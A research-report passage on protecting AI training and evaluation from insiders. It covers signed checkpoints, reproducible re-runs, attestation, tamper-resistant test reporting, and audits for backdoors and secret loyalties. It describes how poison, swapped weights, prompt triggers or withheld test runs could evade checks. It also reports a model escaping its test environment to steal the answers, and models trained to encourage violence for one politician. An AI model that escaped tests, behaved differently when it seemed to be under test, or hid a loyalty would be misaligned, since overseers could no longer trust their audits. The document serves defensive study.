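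Plan B blocks that route, so the attacker has to corrupt the model before the audit. But the developer doesn't know what data went into training, so auditors have to find the hidden behaviour from the model alone. Davidson expects Plan B to eventually prove insufficient and would use it only while a company builds Plan A. With a complete record, the company can filter the data before training and auditors can search it afterwards.

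Davidson ranks the plans differently as subjects for research. He would put about 55 per cent of additional effort into Plan B, 40 per cent into Plan A and 5 per cent into Plan C. He favours Plan B because companies are most likely to be relying on it if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, and because its higher risk leaves more room for better techniques to help. Plan C gets little because research on it could only demonstrate the danger and so push companies to improve. He describes the note as rough, and a 15-point difference between two guesses shouldn't carry much weight. The ranking by protection is better supported, since each plan adds a safeguard to the one below it.

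At least one company, Anthropic, has since taken a step towards Plan B. By October 2026 it had built a prototype that checks whether its production systems' answers come from a specific set of weights. By January 2027 it aims to have "comprehensive, centralized records" of its critical development work, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems. That would bring it closer to Plan A, provided that no administrator can rewrite the records.

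Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic. He expects that time to come roughly when AI matches human experts at AI research, and he expects such systems to speed up the engineering that tracking requires. The AI systems that built the tracking software would then be insiders with access to the record. A system that wanted to influence its successors could leave itself a way to add data without logging it, so the tracking code would need at least as much independent review as the reward code.

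## Verifying the training run and the deployed model

The developer has to confirm that the approved code and data produced the weights, and that the model serving customers uses those same weights. Even a perfect record of the approved data doesn't prove that the training computers used it. An administrator of those computers could pause a run, train the model on a few hundred extra documents and resume, without touching the signed dataset. Somebody could also replace the finished model after it passed its safety tests.

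### Signed checkpoints

The simplest check is whether a file has changed. A developer can hash and sign a checkpoint in the same way as a dataset. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for this. A program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), and signs the list of hashes.

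Google (2025) recommends signing the model during training and verifying the signature before every use, such as uploading the model to an internal library, building it into a product or starting another training run from it. This takes little computation. At a quarter of a gigabyte a second, one processor core would take 67 minutes to hash a one-terabyte checkpoint, and a thousand cores would take about four seconds.

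As with a dataset, a valid signature doesn't show what happened before the signing. Google's guarantee depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy, which a developer worried about insiders can't assume. Frequent signing narrows down when a change happened. Banerjee and Aarne write that crude edits, such as adding random noise to the weights, are also fairly easy to spot, because the model suddenly becomes worse at predicting text than its logged checkpoints were. A short burst of competent extra training probably wouldn't stand out this way.

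### Reproducible software builds

Engineers review a training program as source code, but the computers run a compiled version. An insider who controlled the compiling machine could add code that no reviewer would see. To detect this, two teams can compile the same source on separate machines, with the same compiler and settings, and compare hashes of the results. If the hashes match, the program corresponds to the source, unless someone has compromised both machines in the same way.

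Compiling a program twice is easy, and most of the work is in removing everything that varies between builds, such as timestamps and library versions. Even if the two builds match, the source could still be harmful, or the training computers could have run a different program.

The same idea would be even more useful for weights. Another team could repeat the training from the approved code and data and check that the result had the same hash. But repeating a frontier run costs as much as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that repeated every run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Two runs from the same code and data also usually produce different weights, so the hashes would usually differ even if nobody had tampered with either run.

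### Why two honest runs differ

Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

The second line gives 0 because the format has no way to write −65,503, which the computer rounds to −65,504.

A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among many small units. The order in which it combines their results can depend on which unit finishes first, how much other work the GPU is doing, and the chip's design. When Badash and colleagues gave two Nvidia chips the same short calculation, one returned 0 and the other 0.0020. Such differences build up over a training run until the weights no longer match.

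An auditor who re-runs part of the training could accept small differences between the reported weights and the re-run weights. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the two by how far the weights moved during that part of training, and accept the result if the ratio is below a threshold. But an attacker could try to make changes that stay below the threshold, and Badash and colleagues note that nobody has shown such tolerances to be safe against deliberate exploitation.

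### Progress on exact re-running

In September 2025 the American company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation in chatbots' answers to batching, in which a server processes many users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The company rewrote the relevant kernels (small programs that run on a GPU) to keep the order fixed, and the model it tested then gave identical output 1,000 times. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown at about 61.5 per cent.

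The slowdown from making results reproducible has since shrunk. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model, describes kernels that give reproducible results in pre-training, post-training and use, with "minimal performance overhead". In one part of training, GPU units used to add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finished. DeepSeek gave each unit its own storage and now adds up the results in a fixed order. The company wanted reproducibility partly for debugging, which is encouraging because engineers are more likely to maintain a feature they use every week than one that only auditors need.

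*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) kept the fast kernels and fixed only the choices that depended on the batch. Its system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes already built into two popular serving programs.

Detent also works for reinforcement learning, which had been particularly hard to check because the model writes the data during training. Normally, when a trainer recomputed the probabilities of the tokens a model had written, only 1.0 to 47.7 per cent matched exactly. With Detent, all of them matched, and the researchers could replay the answers of a 70-billion-parameter model bit for bit. They did this on four GPUs, far fewer than a frontier run uses.

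Badash and colleagues wrote a program, Hawkeye, that reproduces a GPU's results bit for bit on an ordinary processor, without changing how the GPU computes. To build it, they fed carefully chosen numbers to three generations of Nvidia chips and worked out how each one adds and rounds. Hawkeye reproduced multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices exactly. The trainer doesn't have to slow down or store anything extra, whereas an earlier scheme, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), required the trainer to store rounding decisions for the auditor. However, Hawkeye covers only matrix multiplication, and ordinary processors are much slower than GPUs at it.

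AI agents could undo some of this progress. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined 83 published agent-written kernels and found 19 whose results changed with the batch. When they added automatic checks to the agents' work, the share that passed rose from 67.6 to 91.9 per cent. A developer that lets agents speed up its training code would need to run such checks after every change.

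### Re-running a random sample

Exact re-running is becoming practical, but repeating a whole run is too expensive, so an auditor can repeat part of it. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and signs a checkpoint at the end of each. The auditor picks 50 segments at random, re-runs each from the previous checkpoint using the approved code and data, and compares the result with the signed checkpoint at the segment's end. This takes 5 per cent of the original run's computing.

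If an insider altered *a* of the *N* segments and the auditor re-runs *n*, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵃ.

| Altered segments | 50 re-run | 250 re-run | 500 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 100 | more than 99% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

Spot checks are therefore good at catching widespread tampering but often miss an attack that needs only a few steps. If only one of the 1,000 segments had been altered, the auditor would have to re-run 950 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

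An attack might need to poison very few training steps. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly's experiment came to about 420,000 tokens, and Choi and colleagues trained their small model on 491,520 tokens at each step, so all the poison would have fitted into one step. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents, and putting them all in one step might not work as well. But scattering would help the auditor. If each document went into a different step, replaying a random 1 per cent of all steps would catch at least one of the 250 about 92 per cent of the time.

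The auditor can also concentrate on the riskiest parts of the run. Insiders have their greatest advantage in fine-tuning on worked examples, which usually takes a small fraction of the computing that pre-training does, so it makes sense to re-run all of the fine-tuning and spot-check the rest. Deterrence also helps, but not equally against all attackers. A 5 per cent chance of prison might put off an engineer with a grudge, but it would do little to deter a foreign agency using the engineer's stolen password.

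The choice of segments must stay secret until the developer has signed the checkpoints, or an insider could alter only the segments the auditor will skip. The check will also pass if the approved dataset is already poisoned, because a faithful re-run will reproduce the poisoned weights.

### Proof-of-training-data protocols

A proof-of-training-data protocol lets a trainer convince someone that a model was trained on particular data. In Choi and colleagues' version, the trainer hands over the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the auditor runs tests that need little compute before deciding which segments of training to re-run.

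One test relies on the fact that a model predicts text better just after training on it. For a piece of text *d* and weights *W*, the researchers define memorisation as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. *M* jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*, then fades. If the jump is missing for most of the text in a segment, the model probably didn't train on it.

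Another safeguard stops a trainer from inventing an innocent dataset to fit weights that already exist. The trainer computes a random seed from the hashes of all the data, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data would change both completely.

Running these tests on 1 per cent of the data adds about 1.3 per cent to the cost of training, not counting any re-runs. A pass is good evidence that the model trained on most of the data its developer declared, but much weaker evidence that it trained on nothing else, because an auditor can't test for memorisation of undeclared documents. Large additions still showed up in other ways. When the researchers secretly added 5 per cent computer code to one segment, the weights moved unusually far. But they concede that the method misses small additions, including those that could insert backdoors,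 and that it doesn't cover reinforcement learning. The method seems more useful to a regulator checking a company's general claims than to a company looking for a few hundred poisoned examples.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records every training step in a signed chain. Each record contains a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights before and after the step. The software then computes a random number from the record to decide whether to replay the step, so the trainer can't know beforehand which steps will be safe to falsify. With 1 per cent of steps replayed, training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long and used 1.11 times as much memory.

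The system caught nearly all attacks that spread meaningful amounts of poison evenly over the run, but a single falsified step would still escape replay 99 times in 100. An auditor can also use the record to compare every step's data hash with the approved dataset, which takes little compute. An insider who adds documents therefore has to record approved data for that step while training on something else, and only a replay of the step would reveal the mismatch.

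The protection also requires the software that signs the record to be genuine and unaltered. In the fast version, this software is a deliberately scrambled program on the trainer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. That is a strong assumption about an administrator who has months to try.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a calculation was correct without trusting the trainer's computer or seeing the inputs. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer commits to a dataset by publishing a hash, draws examples from it in a way others can check, proves that each update followed the rules, and combines these proofs into one for the verifier.

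The obstacle is computing time. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, one update of a trillion-parameter model would take about a day, and a training run needs many thousands of updates. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) suggests starting with fine-tuning methods that change only a small add-on to the model.

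### Hardware attestation

Attestation relies on the chip to report what it ran. The manufacturer puts a private key inside each chip, where nobody is supposed to be able to read it. As the computer starts, protected hardware hashes the firmware and the training program. A verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes, so nobody can reuse an old report. The verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hashes against a list of approved software.

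If the approved program also hashes the data it reads and the weights it writes, the signed report links the program, data and weights. This comes closest to directly showing that the approved code and data produced these weights. It covers every step, including a single altered step that a spot check would probably miss, and takes far less computing than repeating the run. However, the developer needs suitable chips throughout the cluster, because one unprotected machine could pass altered results to the rest.

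An attested program can still contain a flaw or train on poisoned data. Attestation also requires trusting the hardware manufacturer and anyone who can get at its keys. People with physical access to the computers must be trusted too, because these protections were designed mainly against malicious software. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the keys that some Intel processors use for attestation. Data-centre technicians are insiders, so a developer that relies on attestation also needs locked racks and a two-person rule for opening them.

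### Swapped weights and prompts

Under Davidson's Plan C, customers could still get a different model from the one that passed its audit, and checks on the training run don't prevent this swap. Banerjee and Aarne think signed checkpoints are the most promising defence. The server should refuse to load weights without a valid signature, and no single administrator should be able to turn that check off.

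A product can be compromised even if its weights are correct, as the Grok prompt changes showed. Forethought describes a more serious case, in which the model has a backdoor and an insider adds its trigger to the system prompt after the model has passed its audit. The weights and the prompt may each look harmless on their own. The signed release should therefore include the system prompt, safety filters and settings along with the weights, and a change to any of these should require new approval.

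Signing the stored files doesn't prove which model produced a particular answer. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, Sharif proposes signing each answer in a way that links it to a version of the model. The signature would be only as trustworthy as the server holding the key, but attested hardware could protect that key. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also describes zero-knowledge proofs that a committed model produced a given answer, though these also take a lot of computation.

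An auditor can do a check that takes less computation by rerunning a random sample of real requests on a trusted copy of the approved model and comparing the results. On an ordinary server this produces false alarms, because the same model's answers can change with the server's load. Xin and colleagues found that changing the load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems. On a server with reproducible output, a single mismatch is a reason to investigate. The auditor should compare both the text and the probabilities the model assigned to each word, since two slightly different models can easily choose the same words.

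If a substituted model answered one request in a thousand, a random sample of 3,000 would include at least one of its answers about 95 per cent of the time. If it answered only one in a million, perhaps because the insider was targeting a single customer, the same sample would include one of its answers 0.3 per cent of the time. That customer would do better to ask for attestation of its own connection.

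Test questions are less useful if they come from an account that an insider can recognize as an auditor's, because the insider could route that account's questions to the approved model and everyone else's to another. The insider could also falsify the server's log of answers, so a separate system should record what customers actually receive.

### Who checks the checking tools

Every method here uses software to hash, compile, replay or compare, and someone could tamper with that software too. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described such an attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could have found this change, so he also made the compiler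 recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He could then restore the clean source code, and any new compiler that the altered one built from it would still add the backdoor to the login program.

Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code. In the passage that Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) reprints, he adds that he could have tampered with another program that handles programs, or even with a processor's microcode, where the change would be harder to find. An AI developer's trusted base therefore includes the compiler, the hashing program and the replay software.

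Independently built tools can make that base less fragile. David A. Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation describes a test for compilers. Suppose a developer distrusts compiler A but has its source code. The developer compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, T, to get a new compiler, X, and then uses X to compile the same source again. If nobody has tampered with A and builds are reproducible, the result should match A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's trick, the result will differ, unless T contains the same trick. The developer only has to be sure that nobody has compromised both compilers in the same way, not that T is perfect.

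Training is harder to check this way. To get exactly the same weights, an auditor will usually want to use the developer's own kernels. But if a hostile engineer has altered those kernels, the original run and the re-run will both include the alteration, and their results will match. Hawkeye partly solves this. It is separately written software that reproduces the chips' matrix multiplications exactly, so a mismatch between its results and a kernel's could expose a bad kernel. Building a second version of everything else would be expensive, and different people would have to write it. Two verification programs written by copies of the same AI agent could easily share a flaw.

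## Making evaluation results hard to falsify

A developer that can prove how it trained a model still has to test what the model does, and it relies on people to report the results honestly. Changing a test result can be much easier than changing a model. An insider who wants a risky model released may only have to leave out one test run.

An evaluation result depends on someone's honesty in at least five ways.

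| What has to be true | What a hostile insider could do | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The testers used the right checkpoint | Give them a weaker or better-behaved version | Publish the checkpoint's hash with the result |
| The model had not seen the test items | Put the items in the training data | Keep the items outside the company |
| The testers tried hard enough | Allow too few attempts or withhold useful tools | Fix the effort in advance and have a second team repeat the test |
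| The report includes every run | Repeat the test and report the most convenient run | Fix the number of runs and deposit the raw logs with a third party |
| The scoring was fair | Mark successes as failures | Have somebody else rescore the raw logs |

Most ways of distorting an evaluation result also happen by mistake, which gives a hostile tester an easy excuse. Whether an insider wants a high or a low score depends on the test. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help with something like a cyberattack, so a low score makes the model easier to release. Leaked test items normally raise a score, but an insider who knew the items could train the model to fail them.

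The model being tested may also cheat. In July 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a cybersecurity test with its safety restrictions switched off. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the model broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, to steal the answers. Keeping answers outside the company therefore isn't enough if the model can reach them, and testers need to check how a model found an answer before they count it.

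### Plans and repeated tests

Suppose a company will add stricter safeguards to any model that solves at least 10 of 50 hacking exercises. A model with a 24 per cent chance of solving each exercise solves 12 on average, so it should get the safeguards. But it has about a 21 per cent chance of solving fewer than 10 in a single run. Someone who runs the test ten times has a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one such run, and can report only that run without inventing any numbers. If the company averages all ten runs, the chance of wrongly skipping the safeguards falls below 2 per cent.

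Testers can also lower a score by not trying very hard, for instance by giving the model few attempts. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts at an exercise has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in 100.

A plan written before the first run takes away most of this freedom. It states how many runs and attempts the testers will make, which tools the model gets, how they will score the answers, and what score triggers the safeguards. The team sends a hash of the plan to an outside auditor, so nobody can change the plan unnoticed after the results are known. Honest testers discover broken exercises halfway through, so the plan has to allow dated amendments, and the auditor should read those most carefully.

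A plan doesn't ensure that the testers are competent, so a second team should repeat the test with its own software and without seeing the first team's results. If the scores differ, the higher one usually deserves more weight, because a model that breaks into a practice network leaves a transcript that anyone can check, whereas a failure may only mean that the testers held back. If the company uses the highest score whose successes have been verified, and at most *k* teams are compromised, then *k* + 1 teams are enough, because at least one will be honest. This assumes that honest teams are competent. Averaging the scores would let a dishonest team pull the result down.

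### From the plan to the published figure

Under these rules, the lead tester plans for two teams to each run all 50 exercises ten times, and deposits a hash of the plan with an auditor. The company will use the higher of the two teams' averages.

The company then has to identify the model. Testers often work with a different version from the one the company intends to release, so the hash of the release version isn't enough. A released model refuses many hacking requests, so testing it might show how often it refuses but little about what it can do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. If the testers use one, the company should record the hashes of both versions, along with signed training records showing how they are related. Otherwise an insider could supply a weaker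 model and attribute the mismatched hash to the removal of refusals.

An outside organisation wrote 25 of the exercises and runs them on its own servers, so it knows how often the company has used them. Company staff wrote the other 25. Suppose the model solves 9 of the outside exercises in one run but only 3 of the company's. If the two sets are equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about one time in 20. A gap that lasted through all ten runs would be good reason to ask whether someone had trained the model to fail the exercises that staff could read. The organisation should replace its exercises after the test, because the company's logs may then contain them.

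During the test, the system sends each transcript, including those from runs that crash, to a third party as soon as the model produces it. The auditor compares the number of transcripts with the plan and with the company's records of computing use. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), gaps in those records could indicate an attempt to mislead auditors. However, auditors are more likely to spot a secret training run in the records than a few extra test runs, which could easily pass for ordinary research.

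Scoring is simple here, because each exercise hides a file and the model either retrieves it or doesn't. Other tests, such as those asking for advice on laboratory work, need human or AI graders, who shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. Delaney and colleagues warn that a hostile employee or AI model could corrupt AI graders, so the third party should have a different grader rescore a random sample of the answers.

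Suppose the first team's average is 7 and the second's is 12, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Investigators find in the logs that a wrong setting stopped many of the first team's attempts early. They might never learn whether somebody chose that setting on purpose, but the company can correct the result without knowing. It publishes the corrected score of 12 out of 50, along with the lower score and the reason for it, the hashes, and any amendments to the plan.

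### Tests inside attested hardware

All this still relies on the people who run the test and hold the logs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) moves part of this work to a protected area of a processor, which can sign evidence of what it ran. An auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and questions. The auditor encrypts these and sends them to the protected area, and the developer does the same with the model, so neither sees the other's material. The processor runs the test and releases a single overall score, with a signed statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, code and questions. The statement goes into a public log. A customer can later check that the model answering their requests is the one that received that score.

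This makes it much harder to switch checkpoints, leak the questions or alter the score. But the researchers assume that nobody blocks communications, so an insider who controls the network may still be able to stop an unwelcome score from reaching the log. The auditor should therefore expect one score for each planned run and investigate any that are missing.

The researchers tested a prototype on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compressed to fit in the protected memory. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of 12 cents, or about 48 times as much. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but its later prices show that this figure is for an ordinary processor without the protection. The researchers expect a version for suitable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

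Compression also changes the model under test. The compressed version answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the original. A frontier model needs many GPUs at once, which the hardware did not support in 2025, so a developer with only that hardware would have had to test a smaller model instead.

Releasing only one score protects the questions, but it also prevents anyone from reading the transcripts and noticing a setting that stops attempts early. The method suits a fixed list of questions better than a long hacking exercise. For a hacking exercise, the developer could instead attest the software that runs it and still deposit the full logs.

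### Volkswagen's emissions software

Testers can follow a test honestly and still get the wrong answer if the product behaves differently in use. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised when a diesel car was being tested for emissions. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

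Hashing the software would not have exposed the fraud, because the car in the laboratory and the car on the road ran the same program. Attested hardware would not have exposed it either, because the test result was genuine. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road results by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads.

The closest equivalent in AI is a backdoored model that behaves well whenever it appears to be under test. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attacker who makes the backdoor require two triggers at once, one of which the company's own tests would never contain. An evaluator can make the test harder to recognise by using real customers' requests, with personal details removed, and by testing through accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts. These methods help only if the trigger happens to appear during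 testing. Examining the model itself is a separate and difficult job.

Even without a backdoor, a model in use can differ from the one that was audited. Brundage and colleagues call one form of this configuration drift, in which the weights stay the same but someone relaxes a filter, adds a tool or edits the system prompt after the audit. They suggest that audit findings should lapse automatically when such changes undermine the auditor's assumptions. They also warn that an auditor may correctly report that a company's best-known model is well controlled but miss a riskier one that only staff use.

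Volkswagen's deception involved engineers and managers inside the company, so a second team of its employees might well have produced the same false assurance as the first. The West Virginia researchers could get hold of the cars and drive them, but outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if the company gives them access.

### What outside evaluators can check

Most outside evaluators can't yet check much of this. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most had the same access to models as ordinary users, only a few had early or privileged access, and very few could look at a model's internals. Companies arranged tests under confidential contracts and sometimes did not name the evaluators. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models, so they have an interest in arguing for more auditing.

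The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months testing one system, with a limited set of internal documents. At the second, they work for months, repeat a sample of the company's evaluations, and use statistical signatures to check whether the audited and deployed models match. Audits at these two levels may find mistakes but are less likely to find deliberate fraud. The third level gives auditors access to the models' internals and authority to examine any area of concern. The fourth adds unannounced inspections and several independently chosen teams. In January 2026 the paper suggested that the third level might be feasible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if companies and governments invested soon.

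These levels mainly concern a company that deceives its auditor. A company deceived by its own employee has good reason to hand over the logs, so a second-level audit might catch a lone insider even if it would miss a fraud run by management.

Outsiders sometimes get deeper access after an incident. Following the Hugging Face break-in, two staff members of METR, which evaluates frontier models, and a contractor for Redwood Research examined how the OpenAI agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. Such an investigation can establish what happened in a known incident, but it gives less protection against a falsified result that nobody has noticed.

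The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026, is supposed to lead to regular outside audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: each company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks them, an external auditor assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees the process. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord.

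The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Mascellino lists cyber, biological and chemical risks among the subjects of the accord's controls, but does not mention falsified test results. An auditor assessing whether the controls work could reasonably ask whether somebody can change a score unnoticed. But the standards are internal, and an auditor may have no reason to check this if the company's standards don't cover the integrity of its evaluations.

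California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably protect a company deceived by its own employee. Delaney and colleagues note that signatories of the EU's code of practice must protect against insider threats, including sabotage by models. Neither appears to require an outsider to compare a published score with the raw logs. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report their defences against insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public description could help a hostile employee. That seems sensible, but the public would have to rely on the regulator.

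### Hostile auditors

An auditor with access to unreleased models is also an insider, and an intelligence service could recruit one. A small testing organisation may be an easier target than an AI company that employs former FBI and CIA officers. This is a good reason to restrict what auditors can do. They need to run tests and read logs, but they don't need permission to change the weights, and the organisation that holds the test items doesn't need the company's training code.

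Using several auditors makes a false result harder to sustain but a leak more likely. Suppose each of five outside teams independently has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised. The chance that all five are compromised is about three in a billion, so at least one honest team will almost certainly check the result. But the chance that at least one team is compromised and can leak what it sees is about 10 per cent. Schnabl and colleagues describe the same trade-off for hardware. Running a test on several makers' chips lets people choose which maker to trust, but one compromised chip could leak both the model and the questions. A company can limit the damage from a leak by showing each team only the material for its own part of the audit.

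Even when no spies are involved, auditors can lose their independence. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, and evaluators already depend on their goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that staff wait before moving between auditors and AI companies, and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

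A developer could find out how well its auditor and its own controls work together by attacking both. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which teams from intelligence agencies test AI companies' security. One such team could try to change a test result before publication, with help from one volunteer at the company and another at the auditor.

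## Searching a finished model for hidden behaviour

Nobody can yet examine a finished large language model and reliably tell whether it has hidden behaviour. If somebody could, developers would have much less need for signed records, replayed training and independent reviewers. Audits work fairly well when the auditor already knows roughly what to look for, but badly otherwise. The training data is often the best place to find out what to look for.

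A black-box audit uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box audit also examines the model's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text).

### A loyalty that questions did not reveal

In May 2026 Lamerton and Roger published the most direct test so far of whether questioning can expose a secret loyalty. They trained the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model, to favour one politician, whom they do not name. When a user with extreme views wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence. With everyone else they behaved like ordinary assistants.

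The training set contained 60,237 invented conversations. Some showed the loyal behaviour, and others showed the model refusing a user who was not extreme or who supported a different politician. The refusals made the loyalty precise. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them also encouraged extremists who supported other politicians in 19 per cent of test conversations. Each of the three models trained with them did so in at most 1 per cent, and showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of the conversations that met its conditions.

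The researchers then audited the models with five black-box techniques. They asked directly about loyalties, started an answer for the model to continue (in two versions), dropped the chat format, and let the model write the user's side of the conversation. With each technique, they collected 30 answers per model at each of five levels of auditor knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Best result for any technique on any of the three models |
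|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The conditions that activate this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the conditions | 17% |
| 5 | Both | 33% |

The 17 per cent is five of the 30 answers the 7-billion-parameter model gave when asked directly. Over all five techniques, the level 4 figure was between 3 and 6 per cent.

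These percentages count answers, so an auditor who received five correct admissions might well have investigated further. But the researchers could recognise a correct admission because they knew what they had planted. A real auditor would not know, and models often invent secret loyalties when asked about them. The researchers checked by hand the 106 answers that an AI judge had flagged as admissions and rejected 35, even though the judge had a full description of the real loyalty.

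Draganov's team also tried Petri, an automated auditor, on their poisoned models. It did no better until it was given both the politician's identity and the conditions. It then drew out the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the trained models. However, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of such conversations, so a high rate is weak evidence without an untrained model for comparison.

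Comparing answers about different politicians works better. When the researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter model the level 5 questions, 18 per cent of its answers about the politician it was loyal to revealed the loyalty, compared with 4 to 8 per cent of its answers about four others. An auditor could in principle test every plausible beneficiary this way, but 100 possible beneficiaries, 50 possible conditions and 20 audits of each combination would require 100,000 audits.

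A broader loyalty might be harder to find, because it has no fixed trigger. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that the auditor has fewer possibilities to consider, since a trigger can be almost anything but only so many governments, companies and powerful people could plausibly arrange for a model to serve them. The paper also suggests looking for signs that a model considered helping somebody and decided against it, which might show up in white-box tests even if the model never acted. Nobody has shown that this works on a broader loyalty.

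### Reading the training data instead

Lamerton and Roger had more success examining the training data. They mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones at three concentrations and trained a model on each mixture. All three models still showed the loyalty, in 56 to 65 per cent of suitable conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. Its instructions did not mention loyalty or politicians.

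| Poisoned share of the mixture | Poisoned conversations to expect in 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

These samples are very small. Seven conversations picked at random from the first mixture would include five or more poisoned ones only about once in 2,000 tries, so that result is good evidence that the monitor can recognise this poison. Three picked at random from the last mixture would include at least one poisoned conversation about 9 per cent of the time, so the bottom row is very weak evidence. The monitor also probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations.

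Even so, one flagged conversation gives an investigator a politician's name, which the first three levels of auditor lacked.

The method would be harder to use on a large dataset with little poison. In each sample, two clean conversations, or about 2 per cent, received the top rating. At that rate, a dataset of a million examples would produce about 20,000 false alarms, while a backdoor might involve only a few hundred poisoned examples. The poison in this experiment was also conspicuous because it consisted of conversations about political violence. Draganov's poison was less obvious, and an AI judge mostly missed it.

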